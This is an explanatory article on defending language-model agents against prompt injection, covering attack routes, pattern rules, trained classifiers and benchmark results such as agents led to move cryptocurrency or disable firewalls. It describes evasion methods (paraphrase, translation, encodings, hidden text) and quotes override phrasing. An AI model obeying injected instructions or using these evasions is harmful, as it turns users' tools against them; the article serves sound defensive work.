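# Layered input screening for prompt injection, and safeguards that cannot be switched off

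## What prompt injection is and what an input screen does

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The attacker writes text that makes the model follow their instructions instead of those of its user or its operator, the person or organisation that deploys and configures the system. An attack on a chatbot that can only produce text may lead to an embarrassing answer. The risk is greater with an agent, a system in which the model can also send email, run code or open files, because the attacker gains some control over those actions.

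An input screen is a set of checks that software runs on text before the model acts on it, to identify text that probably contains an injection. Builders usually combine several checks, called layers, ranging from fixed rules that need little computation to trained classifiers and a second language model that judges the text.

### Instructions and data in one stream

In an email assistant, the developer writes standing instructions, the user types a request, and the software fetches the email. The model receives all three as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text, and predicts the next token from everything before it. David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), that a model at this level has no separate categories for data and instructions.

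Suppose a user asks a model to summarize this email from a colleague: "The budget meeting has moved to Thursday at ten. Please reply to confirm that you can come." A good summary says that the colleague would like a confirmation. But the email's second sentence is a request, phrased much like the user's own, and a model that can send email might send the reply. The colleague wrote an ordinary email to a person, with no attack intended, and the software gave it to a model that had to infer from context whose request to carry out. An attacker deliberately exploits the same uncertainty.

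Screening is difficult because ordinary correspondence is full of harmless requests, and a check that flagged every one would make the assistant useless.

Developers can put labels around the email to mark it as data and train the model to rank the user's request above anything inside the labels. Both help, and David C cites Microsoft research in which marking the data sections made injection harder. But neither prevents the model from treating a sentence in the email as an order, because the labels are more text in the same sequence and the training only makes the right response more likely.

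### Where the name came from

In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples of a translation prompt for OpenAI's GPT-3. When the text to be translated contained an instruction, the model followed it instead of translating it. Goodside then added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain tricks, but the model still followed the instruction.

The next day, the software developer Simon Willison argued in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022) that this was a security flaw and proposed calling it "prompt injection". He based the name on SQL injection, an old attack on websites in which a visitor types text into a form and the site's database executes part of it as a command. (SQL is the language programs use to query databases.) Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately,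 so that the database never interprets the text as a command.

Willison hoped for something similar, with one slot for instructions and another for data. A reader told him that one version of GPT-3 already had two slots like these, and that injections placed in the data slot still worked. Four days after his first post, Willison wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably. In April 2023 he added a note to the first post saying that separate slots looked extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to build on the current architecture of language models.

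### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

Goodside's examples were direct injection, in which the user types the hostile text. This mostly harms the operator. For example, the attacker can get a copy of the hidden instructions or make the bot abandon the job it was deployed to do.

Indirect injection sits in material that the model reads in the course of its work, such as a web page, an email or a tool result (the text that comes back when an agent runs a search or queries a database). Here the attacker needs no access to the system at all, and the victim is usually an innocent user. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first systematic account of it. They demonstrated attacks on Bing's chat service, which ran on GPT-4, on code-completion tools, and on test applications of their own. They described several routes of delivery:

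- An attacker can leave text where a search engine or a retrieval system will pick it up.
- An attacker can send it straight to the target, for instance by email.
- An attacker can trick users into pasting it in themselves.
- An attacker can conceal it, for example inside an image or in encoded form.

The paper classifies attacks by their consequences, because the researchers expected techniques to change. Its categories cover data theft, fraud, intrusion into connected systems, malware (including injections that spread from one user's assistant to another's), manipulated summaries and denial of service.

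They observed that some systems of the time filtered what users typed but not retrieved text, so an attacker could simply put the injection in the retrieved text. They also observed that the pasted snippet fits neither category neatly, because the user enters the text but is also the person it harms. A screen that lets through everything from trusted users will miss it.

Jailbreaking has a different aim from prompt injection, which is to make a model drop restrictions that its developer trained into it, such as a refusal to produce certain kinds of content. The conflict is between the user and the developer, and it doesn't have to involve a third party's document. People often mix up the two terms. Collard (2026), in *Beware the poisoned prompt*, gives "jailbreaking" as a common name for direct injection, and Greshake and colleagues count getting round content restrictions among the uses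 of prompt injection.

Anyone building a screen should still distinguish between them, because an attacker can inject an instruction to do something ordinary. Forwarding an invoice and ranking a job candidate first are legitimate when the right person asks for them. A filter for dangerous or forbidden content will not flag either.

### Where the screen sits

The email assistant handles a message in roughly these steps. The software fetches the message and passes it to the screen. If no layer flags it, the text goes to the model. If one does, the software can block the message, remove the suspect passage, warn the user or hold the message for a person to review. Once the model receives the text, it produces an answer or proposes an action, such as sending a reply. Other software checks whether the assistant has permission to take that action and, for some actions, waits for the user's approval.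 An agent repeats these steps many times in one task, and every web page or tool result it collects is new incoming text.

*Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection* (Smith, 2026) describes a Brazilian case in which lawyers inserted an instruction into a petition, telling the court's AI system to contest the document only superficially. The system flagged and blocked the passage. In Connecticut, a claimant without a lawyer hid white text in his filings that told any AI reviewer to agree with him. The court said it did not use AI to review filings, but it took away his electronic filing privileges after the text came to light. Smith, a solicitor, thinks the most likely victim of such text is the opposing solicitor, who loads the documents into a tool to summarise them. Both attempts were crude, and the Brazilian one used capital letters. The fact that a screen caught it is some evidence that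 screens catch crude attacks, but little evidence of how they handle careful ones.

The screen is one of several defences along this path. The first is training, in which the developer teaches the model to prioritise the operator's and user's instructions over anything in the material it reads. The operator benefits from this training without doing anything, but cannot inspect or repair it.

Limited permissions restrict what a deceived model can do, rather than screening its input for attacks. David C recommends reducing a model's privileges to those of whichever party's text it is processing, a rule that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, the email assistant would lose access to the user's private files while it handled a stranger's message. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Smith also describes, shows why such a rule is attractive.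 A single email could cause that assistant to leak sensitive data, even if the user never opened it. Researchers exposed the flaw, and the attack no longer works.

Human approval comes last, just before the action. A person who has to confirm each outgoing message can catch a reply that nobody asked for. Approval takes time, though, and its protection depends on how carefully the person reads each message.

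Official advice treats all of these as complements. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, includes injection filters among its recommended input controls, alongside minimal permissions and human approval for consequential steps. It also calls for security controls wherever information enters or leaves the system, including in tool calls, and warns against relying on any single mechanism.

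### Misses, false alarms and broken checks

A working screen can make two kinds of error, and a screen can also stop working. The table gives invented figures for a test with 100 attacks and 1,000 harmless inputs, in which the system blocks whatever the screen flags.

| State of the screen | Attacks blocked (of 100) | Harmless inputs blocked (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Working, threshold 0.5 | 90 | 50 |
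| Working, threshold 0.8 | 75 | 10 |
| Broken, fails open | 0 | 0 |
| Broken, fails closed | 100 | 1,000 |

Many checks give each text a score, say from 0 to 1, for how likely it is to contain an injection. The screen flags any text that scores at or above a set threshold. The detection rate is the share of attacks it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags. For example, if a screen with a threshold of 0.5 flags 90 out of 100 attacks and 50 out of 1,000 harmless inputs, its detection rate is 90% and its false positive rate is 5%.

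Raising the threshold to 0.8 lowers the false positive rate to 1%, but it also lowers the detection rate to 75%. Moving the threshold doesn't change the scores, so the builder can only reduce one kind of error by increasing the other, and needs a better check to reduce both.

The two rates are easy to misread because they have different denominators. At the lower threshold, the false positive rate is only 5%, but more than a third of the texts the screen blocks (50 of 140) are harmless. Harmless texts make up a larger share of blocked texts where attacks are rarer than in this test, as they are in most people's inboxes.

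The detection rate also doesn't give the chance that an attack succeeds. The ten attacks that the screen misses at the lower threshold succeed only if the model follows them and neither the permissions nor any human approval stops the resulting action. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal in the whole system. It can be much lower than the share of attacks the screen misses. It can also be too high despite a good detection rate, if the few attacks the screen misses are the ones that work best on the model.

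The last two rows concern a check that has crashed, timed out or lost its connection. A system that fails open lets the input through unchecked, while one that fails closed blocks it. An attacker who can make the check crash can therefore get past it if the system fails open, or halt the service if it fails closed. For agents, the six agencies recommend fail-safe defaults, under which the agent stops in uncertain situations and refers the matter to a human reviewer. This is close to failing closed, except that a harmless email is delayed rather than lost, as long as somebody is there to review it.

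### An estimate, without a boundary

A parameterised query protects a database whatever the visitor types, without having to recognise an attack, whereas an input screen stops only the injections it recognises. When the screen misses one, the model receives the same text it would have received without a screen, in the same stream as its instructions. A better classifier misses fewer injections, but the model still has no boundary between instructions and data.

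In a post, David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be. The post describes detection, labelling and training as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that inherently lacks one. David C is particularly wary of lists of known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways, and warns buyers against any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. An attacker who can retry after each failure has a further advantage that a single detection rate does not measure.

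David C prefers to compare prompt injection to the "confused deputy", a long-standing term in computer security for a component with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable", so whoever owns the risk has to reduce its likelihood and impact, then decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

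Official advice since that post has taken the same position. In their May 2026 guidance, the six agencies say only that strong input controls can "partially mitigate" many common risks, and they advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The NCSC published interim advice on agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models carried out unsanctioned or unintended activity. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the centre told organisations not to rely solely on safeguards inside the model or the agent framework, because these can be insufficient or bypassed. That advice covers more than injection, and formal guidance will eventually replace it.

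David C suggests that a system may not be a good use for a language model if its security cannot tolerate the risk that remains after every effort to reduce it. An email assistant that reads messages from strangers and can also send out the user's private files may well be such a system, even with a very good screen.

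## Choosing which text to screen and writing the rules

An input screen can only check text that the software passes to it, so the builder first lists every route by which text reaches the model and who can write to each one.

### Entry points and who controls them

| Entry point | Who can put text there |
|---|---|
| User messages | The user, anyone whose text the user pastes in, and every member of a group chat |
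| Retrieved documents | Everyone who can add to the collection that the software searches, such as colleagues, customers and suppliers |
| Web pages | The site's owner, and anyone who can post a comment or review there |
| Tool results | Whoever wrote the data that the tool returns (for a mail tool, every sender) |
| Project files | Everyone who can change the project, and the authors of any outside code it uses |
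| Stored memory | The agent, which saves notes from earlier sessions that may repeat text from any other route |
| Images and attachments | Whoever made or sent the file |

A screen on user messages alone covers one row of this table. In the email assistant, it would not check the email, which arrives as a tool result. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) describes a design for chatbots that look up documents before they answer. Its first layer screens only user messages, which addresses only direct injection, so the design needs another layer for the documents.

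Web pages can carry prompt injections in text that browsers don't display. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, 2026) cites a survey of 1.2 billion web addresses by Khodayari and colleagues, who confirmed about 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages. About 70% of the injections were in undisplayed text, such as comments and metadata. Roughly one page was affected per 100,000 addresses, so most alarms would be false even with a low false positive rate.

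Tools bring in text even before the agent uses them. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools, the model reads a description of each tool and its inputs. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026) counts these descriptions as entry points for prompt injection, alongside the tools' output. The tool's supplier writes the descriptions and can change them after the operator has approved the tool.

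Stored memory is hard to screen because it separates text from its origin. If an agent saves a note based on a stranger's email, the note may look like the agent's own work a week later. The builder can screen text both when the agent saves it and when it reads it back, and keep the original sender's name attached. The builder can apply text rules to images and attachments only after other software has extracted their text.

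### The same attack by different routes

In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) tested how much an attack's route to the agent matters. They ran OpenClaw, an agent that can read email, join chats, open files and run commands, on a real virtual machine with accounts and a cryptocurrency wallet that they controlled. The 169 attacks in their benchmark arrive through seven routes (three group-chat services, email, a local file, a public tutorial page and code repositories) and pursue five goals, such as transferring cryptocurrency or turning off the firewall. An attack counted as successful only if it influenced the agent and achieved its goal. A language model judged each run, and the researchers also checked for effects such as sent emails and wallet transactions.

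The test covered five models available in spring 2026. The overall attack success rate was lowest against Claude Opus 4.6, at 10.7%, and highest against Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 29.6%. Across the models, success rates ranged from 2% to 20% for attacks by email and from 0% to 50% for attacks through the local file. In group chats, all 15 attacks succeeded against every model.

The researchers traced much of this to how OpenClaw labelled text. Its software marked text from emails and files as tool results, but it marked messages from anyone in a group chat as coming from the user, as it did the owner's requests. An attacker only needed to be a member of the group, without a private connection to the agent. A builder who uses role labels to choose what to screen would treat those strangers as trusted users, so it is safer to choose based on who can write the text.

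The repository attacks show a limit of any text screen. The agent installed a package that looked legitimate, and the package's code carried out the attack when it ran. The attack needed no instruction to the model, so an injection rule had nothing to find. These attacks succeeded in all four cases for four of the models and in two of the four for Claude Opus 4.6, but four cases per model are too few to estimate a rate.

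### What one commercial screen reads

OpenRouter, a company that forwards developers' requests to many model providers, offers a screen based on fixed patterns and documents its coverage in detail. By default the screen reads the text parts of every message, whatever the message's role, along with the arguments of tool calls if the developer sends them as strings. It would therefore read an email that a mail tool returned as ordinary text. It forwards the following without screening them:

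- files, images, audio and refusal parts
- tool-call arguments sent as a structured object instead of a string
- the model's reasoning from earlier turns, and a field called "prediction"
- blocks in a provider's own format, such as Anthropic's blocks for search results, documents and tool results

The company adds that the list is not exhaustive. Whether a web page is screened depends on the form in which it reaches the model. A page that the developer's own tool fetches and returns as text is screened, but the model gets the same page unscreened if it arrives in one of the provider's search-result blocks.

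A scope setting can narrow the coverage further. OpenRouter's *PromptInjectionScanScope*, a reference page for programmers, lists two values, `all_messages` (the default) and `user_only`. Under `user_only`, the screen would skip the email in the example above. When several sets of rules apply to one request, the broadest scope applies, so a narrow setting in one set doesn't reduce the coverage of another. The excluded fields go unscreened even under `all_messages`.

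These details come from the version of late November 2026. In June, OpenRouter's *Prompt Injection Detection* mentioned no scope setting, listed no exclusions, and described the patterns as running against "all user-supplied message content". A builder who read only that version could not have known which fields to cover by other means. It makes sense to recheck the documentation after each update and to test the coverage directly. Where a product allows custom rules, the builder can add a temporary rule that matches a harmless made-up phrase, send the phrase through every route, and see which routes produce a match.

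The action chosen for a match can also affect which text the filter catches. OpenRouter lets customers flag a request (log it and let it pass), redact the matching text, or block the whole request. The software joins a message's text parts before searching them when it flags or blocks, but searches each part separately when it redacts. Redaction can therefore miss a phrase that spans two parts, even though blocking would catch it.

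### Preparing the text

A pattern matches characters, so small changes that a reader wouldn't notice can stop it from matching. Before applying the rules, the software usually makes extra copies of the text with common disguises undone.

The software starts by standardising characters. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character, has several versions of many letters, such as the full-width Latin letters used in East Asian text. Unicode normalisation converts these to the ordinary form. It does not convert Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones, so the software needs a separate table of look-alikes. The software then removes invisible characters from inside words and decodes special characters that a model can read but a person can't see. Finally, it decodes common encodings, which represent text as strings of other letters and digits.

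Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş audited a screen they had built themselves. It has seven decoders, produces four versions of each input, and tries 93 patterns on each version, for a total of 372 searches. The median time for all of this was 0.63 milliseconds, so computing time is a minor drawback, and the main one is damage to legitimate text.

The screening software should change only its own copies of the text. Persian spelling uses an invisible character to separate parts of a word, and removing it from the text that the model reads would introduce mistakes. Converting look-alike letters would turn Russian words into nonsense. OpenRouter avoids both problems by normalising a copy and forwarding the original.

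Screening a copy of the text with disguises removed can still produce false matches. The company's screen removes accents, so a line that starts with "systém:", using the Czech word for "system", looks like an attempt to imitate the system's own messages. The emoji flags of England, Scotland and Wales contain the same invisible characters that attackers use to hide text, so the software needs an exception for them.

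Redaction removes more text when a match appears only in the normalised or decoded copy. The screen can't locate the exact characters to remove from the original, so it removes the whole segment. A developer who pastes in a long program could lose all of it because of one match in an encoded string. For tool-call arguments in JSON, the software replaces every text value if it finds such a match in any of them.

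The builder also has to decide how tolerant the rules should be of misspellings. OpenRouter allows for one small error or scrambled middle letters in certain words, but only if the corrected phrase matches one of its exact patterns. This condition keeps ordinary technical terms such as "systemd", a Linux component, from triggering a match.

Web pages can contain hidden text in comments or invisible elements. Software can strip these before the page reaches the model, but image descriptions written for blind visitors are also normally not displayed, and the model may need them. If the software keeps these descriptions, the input screen has to check them too.

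A document must be split if it is longer than a detector can read at once. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, divided legal contracts into chunks of 512 tokens for most of their detectors and flagged a contract if any chunk reached the threshold. This rule produces more false alarms in longer documents. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless chunks, and its errors are independent, it will flag about 40% of harmless 50-chunk documents. Splitting can also divide an instruction so that neither chunk contains enough of it to trigger the detector. Overlapping the chunks helps, but the software then has to read some text twice.

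Rules have an advantage over trained detectors in long documents, where detectors often miss a short instruction. A pattern can search the whole document and will match its phrase however much text surrounds it.

Sampling a text takes less work than reading all of it. When Zhao and colleagues inspected long tool outputs for secrets and risky commands, their software sampled regions including the beginning, middle and end, so it could miss an attacker's text that fell between the samples.

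Each chunk should keep a record of its source, including who wrote it, how it arrived and its position in the document. Otherwise a reviewer who receives a flagged passage won't know whether a colleague or a stranger wrote it. *The Mirror Design Pattern* (Corll, 2026) describes a design whose first stage both normalises the text and attaches information about how far to trust it.

### How a rule layer works

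Programmers usually write the rules as regular expressions, which describe patterns in text. A rule can require, for example, one of several verbs to appear within a few words of one of several nouns. Requiring both makes the rule narrower than a list of forbidden words.

Zhao and colleagues included a rule layer in a defence that they built for OpenClaw. Before the model reads anything, the software converts the conversation into a list of turns, keeping each turn's role, its content and, where available, a name and other details. It then searches for six families of patterns:

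- **Instruction override:** text that asks the model to drop or replace its earlier instructions.
- **Policy bypass:** requests to reveal hidden prompts or passwords, or to turn off safety restrictions.
- **Authority spoofing:** text whose writer poses as the system or an administrator, or claims that a security team has approved a dangerous action.
- **Data exfiltration:** attempts to send prompts, passwords or keys to an outside destination.
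- **Hidden content:** web markup that conceals text resembling an instruction, for instance by setting the font size to zero.
- **Structured cue:** suspicious field names in structured data, such as a field that claims to contain a system prompt.

For each match, the software records the rule, the location, a short extract and a severity score. It combines these into an overall score and returns a verdict of "allow", "review" or "block". A separate policy determines what happens to the prompt based on this verdict. The verdict also goes to a gate that checks every tool call before the agent can execute it. An earlier warning can cause the gate to send a call for human review.

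With both the rule layer and the gate in place, none of the benchmark's attacks succeeded against GPT-5.3-Codex, compared with 27.2% without them. In 123 ordinary tasks run with the defence switched on, the gate sent eight of 899 tool calls to a person and blocked one.

The researchers did not report results for the rule layer alone, so its detection rate is unknown. It probably didn't stop all of the attacks, because some of the group-chat messages simply asked for the harmful action, and a plain request to transfer cryptocurrency fits none of the six families. The gate, however, had seven extra policies written for this benchmark, including ones on wallets, firewall settings and email. The zero also counts attacks that the gate referred to a person as stopped, so it depends on that person refusing. The researchers don't claim general protection, and they warn that adding policies may make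 interruptions more frequent.

### Speed, consistency and explanations

Rules are fast enough to run on every piece of text. In the audit by Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, a review by a language model on the same machine took about 2.5 seconds on average, thousands of times longer than the rules took.

Rules are also consistent. They gave the same answer within each of the 1,120 groups of identical texts in the audit's test set. The full system, which also used other checks, gave different final decisions within 13 groups because its thresholds changed after roughly the first 50 requests. Predictable behaviour therefore requires a fixed decision step as well as fixed rules.

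When a rule matches, a reviewer can see the rule and the words that triggered it, and can correct the rule if it was wrong. Corll adds that the first layer should be something the incoming text cannot instruct. A regular expression meets this condition, but a language model used as a judge is itself open to injection.

### How much rules catch

Published detection rates for rules differ widely, because researchers have used different rules on different texts.

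| Test | Rules | Attacks flagged | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rai: passages for a document chatbot | Keyword and pattern filter | 68.8% | 12.9% |
| Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş: inputs for agents with tools | 93 patterns | 61.05% | 6.05% |
| Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş: the same inputs | A broader set of rules | 83.53% | 52.66% |
| Heimann and colleagues: legal contracts | 5 patterns | 22.2% | 0.29% and 0% (two collections) |
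| Corll: public examples in four languages | 75 patterns | 14.1% | Not given |

The two highest detection rates for narrow rules probably overstate how well those rules work. A language model wrote the attacks in Rai's test, and some contained stock phrases that a keyword filter is designed to find. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş tested their rules on the same texts they had used during development. Their broader rules flagged all 747 harmless texts that came in a tool-call format, which suggests that the format triggered them.

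In the contract test, the five narrow patterns wrongly flagged two of 683 contracts in one collection and none of 510 in the other, but they caught only two of the nine kinds of planted instruction. None of the eleven trained detectors in the same test did better on both measures.

Corll reports that the 75 patterns caught 14.1% of the 248 attacks and that 99.2% of the texts they flagged were attacks. The second figure can't be right for the test set described. The patterns caught 35 attacks, so the figure would be 100% with no false alarms and 97.2% with one. The results still suggest that false alarms were rare and that most attacks got through.

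Paraphrase is a large part of the problem. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a test in which a detection engine that relied largely on patterns caught 22 of 30 reworded injections in business documents and wrongly flagged two of 20 harmless documents. The engine caught every attempt to steal data, change the model's role or misuse a tool, but only three of six instruction overrides and one of six attempts to extract the hidden prompt. This may be because an attempt to steal data has to mention the data or a destination, while an instruction override can be worded in many more ways.

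In *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026) found that input filtering was the weakest of five defences for small open models. The ranking may not hold for injection, because most of the prompts in that comparison were jailbreaks. They also point out that someone has to keep adding patterns as new attacks appear.

Translation, like paraphrase, can get an instruction past the rules. A pattern made of English words will not match the same instruction in Portuguese, and converting look-alike letters doesn't help. The builder needs patterns for each language the model can read, or has to accept that the rules cover only some of those languages.

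### A security bulletin that looks like an attack

Suppose a company's security team sends this email to all staff: "Some invoices this week contain a line in white text. It tells AI assistants to disregard their instructions and send the reader's contacts to an outside address. Please report any that you receive."

A rule that looks for "disregard" close to "instructions" can't distinguish an attack from a description of one. Even when it works exactly as its author intended, it will match a bulletin that warns staff about such an attack. If the screen blocks the bulletin, staff who read their mail through the assistant won't get the warning. If the screen redacts the matching words, the warning loses the part that explains the danger.

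In the system that Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş audited, a check meant for the model's output also ran on incoming text. It looked for words such as "password" and blocked 23 harmless requests, including a question about how to reset a forgotten password.

An exception is the obvious fix, but basing it on wording is risky. OpenRouter lets customers exempt phrases they know to be safe, but exempting the phrase in the bulletin would also exempt an attack that used it. The rules of Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş ignore weak signals when the text contains words typical of ordinary work, such as "debug" or "explain", but an attacker can use those words too. An exception for mail from the security team's verified address would be narrower, provided that an outsider can't send mail from it.

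The same sentence can be legitimate in one passage and an injection in another. Rai measured this difficulty with 120 pairs of passages, each pair sharing one such sentence. For example, an instruction to delete earlier output belongs in a manual for disk software but not in a news article. The keyword filter judged both passages correctly in only 21 of the 120 pairs (17.5%), presumably where the surrounding words gave it something else to match. Trained detectors can use more of the context, but they also make this mistake. Corll's classifier wrongly flagged 51.9% of 2,386 harmless documents about security, many of which quoted or discussed attacks.

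## Adding classifiers and language-model judges

A fixed rule matches only the wordings its author thought of. An injection classifier is a small model trained to score how likely a text is to contain an injection. It can recognise wordings that no rule covers, as long as they resemble its training examples. A language-model judge is a larger, general-purpose model that reads the text and answers a question about it. Both can use more of the surrounding text than a rule can, but their mistakes are harder to explain because they can't be traced to a specific rule.

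### From labelled examples to a decision

Most developers of injection classifiers keep their training data private. Li and Liu (2024) published theirs with *InjecGuard*, so their classifier is a convenient example of the steps.

1. The builder collects texts and labels each one as harmless or as an injection. Li and Liu drew on 20 public datasets, added 435 injections in formats such as emails and log files, and ended up with 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 injections.
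2. The builder takes a small language model that has already learned general patterns of language and gives it two outputs, one for each label. Li and Liu started from DeBERTa, a Microsoft model that several other detectors also use.
3. Training software runs the examples through the model, measures how far its outputs are from the labels, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. Li and Liu's software went through all the examples three times.
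4. When a new text arrives, the model produces its two outputs, and the software converts them into a score between 0 and 1.
5. The software flags the text if the score reaches the threshold.

A classifier's score depends on its training data, so a score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean a 90% chance of an attack. About one in five of Li and Liu's training texts was an injection, a far higher share than in an ordinary inbox.

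Scores from different classifiers aren't comparable either. *PIGuard onnx*, a third-party conversion of Li and Liu's classifier, comes with advice to block at 0.9 because the usual threshold of 0.5 stops too much harmless text. The developer of *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M GEOInjection*, a detector for retrieved documents, chose a threshold of 0.9808 to limit the false positive rate to 2% or less. At those settings, the first detector would flag a text that scored 0.95 and the second would let it through. A builder should therefore set the threshold using harmless texts from the system the screen will protect.

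The scores of missed attacks also matter. An attack that scores just below the threshold might still go to a person for review, but one that scores 0.02 looks like a harmless message. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) uses one fixed threshold across different types of attack and measures how confident detectors are when they miss one.

### Meta's Prompt Guard

Meta offers a widely used line of open classifiers. The first, *Prompt Guard 86M*, has 86 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in its main part and 192 million more that represent its vocabulary. It is small enough to run without a graphics processor. Its successor, Prompt Guard 2, comes in two sizes, with 86 million and 22 million parameters in the main part. Meta's documentation page *Llama Prompt Guard 2* still listed it as the current version in August 2026.

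According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, the training data combines harmless web text, ordinary prompts, and known injections and jailbreaks. Meta also added injections that it generated itself and attacks that its testers had used against earlier versions. The company doesn't say how many examples there were. It reports these results:

| Model | AUC, English | Attacks detected at a 1% false positive rate | Agent attacks prevented at a 3% loss of useful work |
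|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 0.987 | 21.2% | 67.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.998 | 97.5% | 81.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 0.995 | 88.7% | 78.4% |

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. The old version already had a nearly perfect AUC, yet it detected only about a fifth of attacks at a threshold strict enough for practical use. AUC covers every threshold, including many that no operator would choose, so a high AUC is weak evidence of how a screen will perform.

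Meta attributes most of the improvement to a change in training. Training now penalizes the model when its outputs for harmless examples become too extreme, which discourages it from fitting those examples too closely. According to Meta, texts that resemble known attacks then reliably get the highest scores, even among unfamiliar material.

The first two columns of results come from Meta's private test of jailbreak detection, so they are weaker evidence about prompt injection. The last column comes from AgentDojo, a test environment in which agents carry out tasks while reading hostile text. Meta also ran the AgentDojo comparison and reports that competing classifiers from ProtectAI and Deepset prevented only 22.2% and 13.5% of attacks.

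Prompt Guard 2 is also meant to flag only explicit attempts to override earlier instructions. Version 1 had a separate "injection" label for text that might cause a model to follow instructions by accident, but Meta dropped it because the category was too broad to be useful. A polite line in a supplier's email requesting a copy of the customer list makes no attempt to override anything, so Prompt Guard 2 isn't meant to flag it.

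Measurements by Mozilla.ai are consistent with this. Its *Prompt Guard* page reports that version 2 detected 97.3% of the attacks in Gandalf, a collection of attempts to get a secret password out of a chatbot, but had an F1 score of only 0.24 on Deepset's injection data. F1 combines the share of attacks that a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. Either misses or false alarms could explain the low score, but misses seem more likely for a model with such a narrow definition.

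Meta recommends training the classifier further on text from the application it will protect. Meta also acknowledges that attackers may design attacks to evade the classifier, and that the 22M model is weaker in languages other than English. Newer open detectors are often just as hard to judge from outside. For example, the developer of *prompt guard oss small* trained it on private data and ran the published tests in August 2026.

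### Learning the wrong cue

Training rewards any feature that separates the two sets of examples. If the word "ignore" is common in the attacks and rare in the harmless texts, a classifier can reduce its error by flagging texts that contain it, and it does not learn from the training that the word is harmless in other sentences.

A classifier can also use a text's source as a cue. Fomin (*When Benchmarks Lie*, 2026) collected 18 datasets of attacks and harmless texts. Six contained only attacks and five only harmless texts. A classifier that can tell company emails from a jailbreak collection by their formatting will label most of those texts correctly without learning what an attack is. Fomin found that a separate classifier could identify a text's dataset 96.6% of the time.

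To measure the effect, Fomin trained classifiers on all the datasets except one, tested them on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. The main classifier had an AUC of 0.996 when training and test texts came from the same datasets, but only 0.912 on unseen datasets. This means that, given one attack and one harmless text, it ranked the harmless text as more likely to be the attack about 88 times in 1,000, up from about 4. Several standard remedies, such as giving some examples more weight, didn't close the gap. Fomin's classifiers use the internal activations of a larger model (the numbers it computes while processing a text), so the size of the drop may differ for a classifier like Prompt Guard.

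Changes in subject matter and format cause different errors. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a detector built on the small model DistilBERT caught only 43.5% of attacks phrased in programming vocabulary, with few false alarms. In legal text, it caught nearly all the attacks but blocked more legitimate questions. Format changes, such as formatting a prompt as a tool result, mostly increased false alarms. A detector trained on chat messages may therefore perform badly on an agent's tool results even when their content is ordinary.

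### NotInject and PIGuard

Programmers normally ask whether they can ignore a warning in their code, but ProtectAI's classifier flagged one such question as an injection. Li and Liu found that the model had concentrated its attention on the word "ignore".

Li and Liu built a test set called NotInject to measure how common this is. They picked out words that ranked much higher by frequency in attacks than in harmless texts. A language model and three people with security expertise then removed words that didn't belong. GPT-4o-mini wrote 339 harmless prompts, in equal groups containing one, two or three of the remaining trigger words, and the researchers checked them by hand. They also measured detection on two collections of attacks and false alarms on ordinary harmless prompts.

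| Detector | NotInject prompts flagged | Ordinary harmless prompts flagged | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 94.7% | 65.9% | 91.5% |
| Fmops | 94.4% | 65.4% | 93.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| Lakera Guard (commercial) | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 (general safety model) | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 13.3% | 9.2% | 79.1% |
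| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |

Llama Guard 3's result shows why NotInject isn't enough on its own to evaluate a detector. All 339 of its prompts are harmless, so a detector that never flags anything would get a perfect score.

Li and Liu trained their own classifier, InjecGuard, with an additional step. After ordinary training, they gave the model every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the model flagged revealed a bias. They then had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences using combinations of those tokens, added the sentences to the training data, and trained a new model from scratch.

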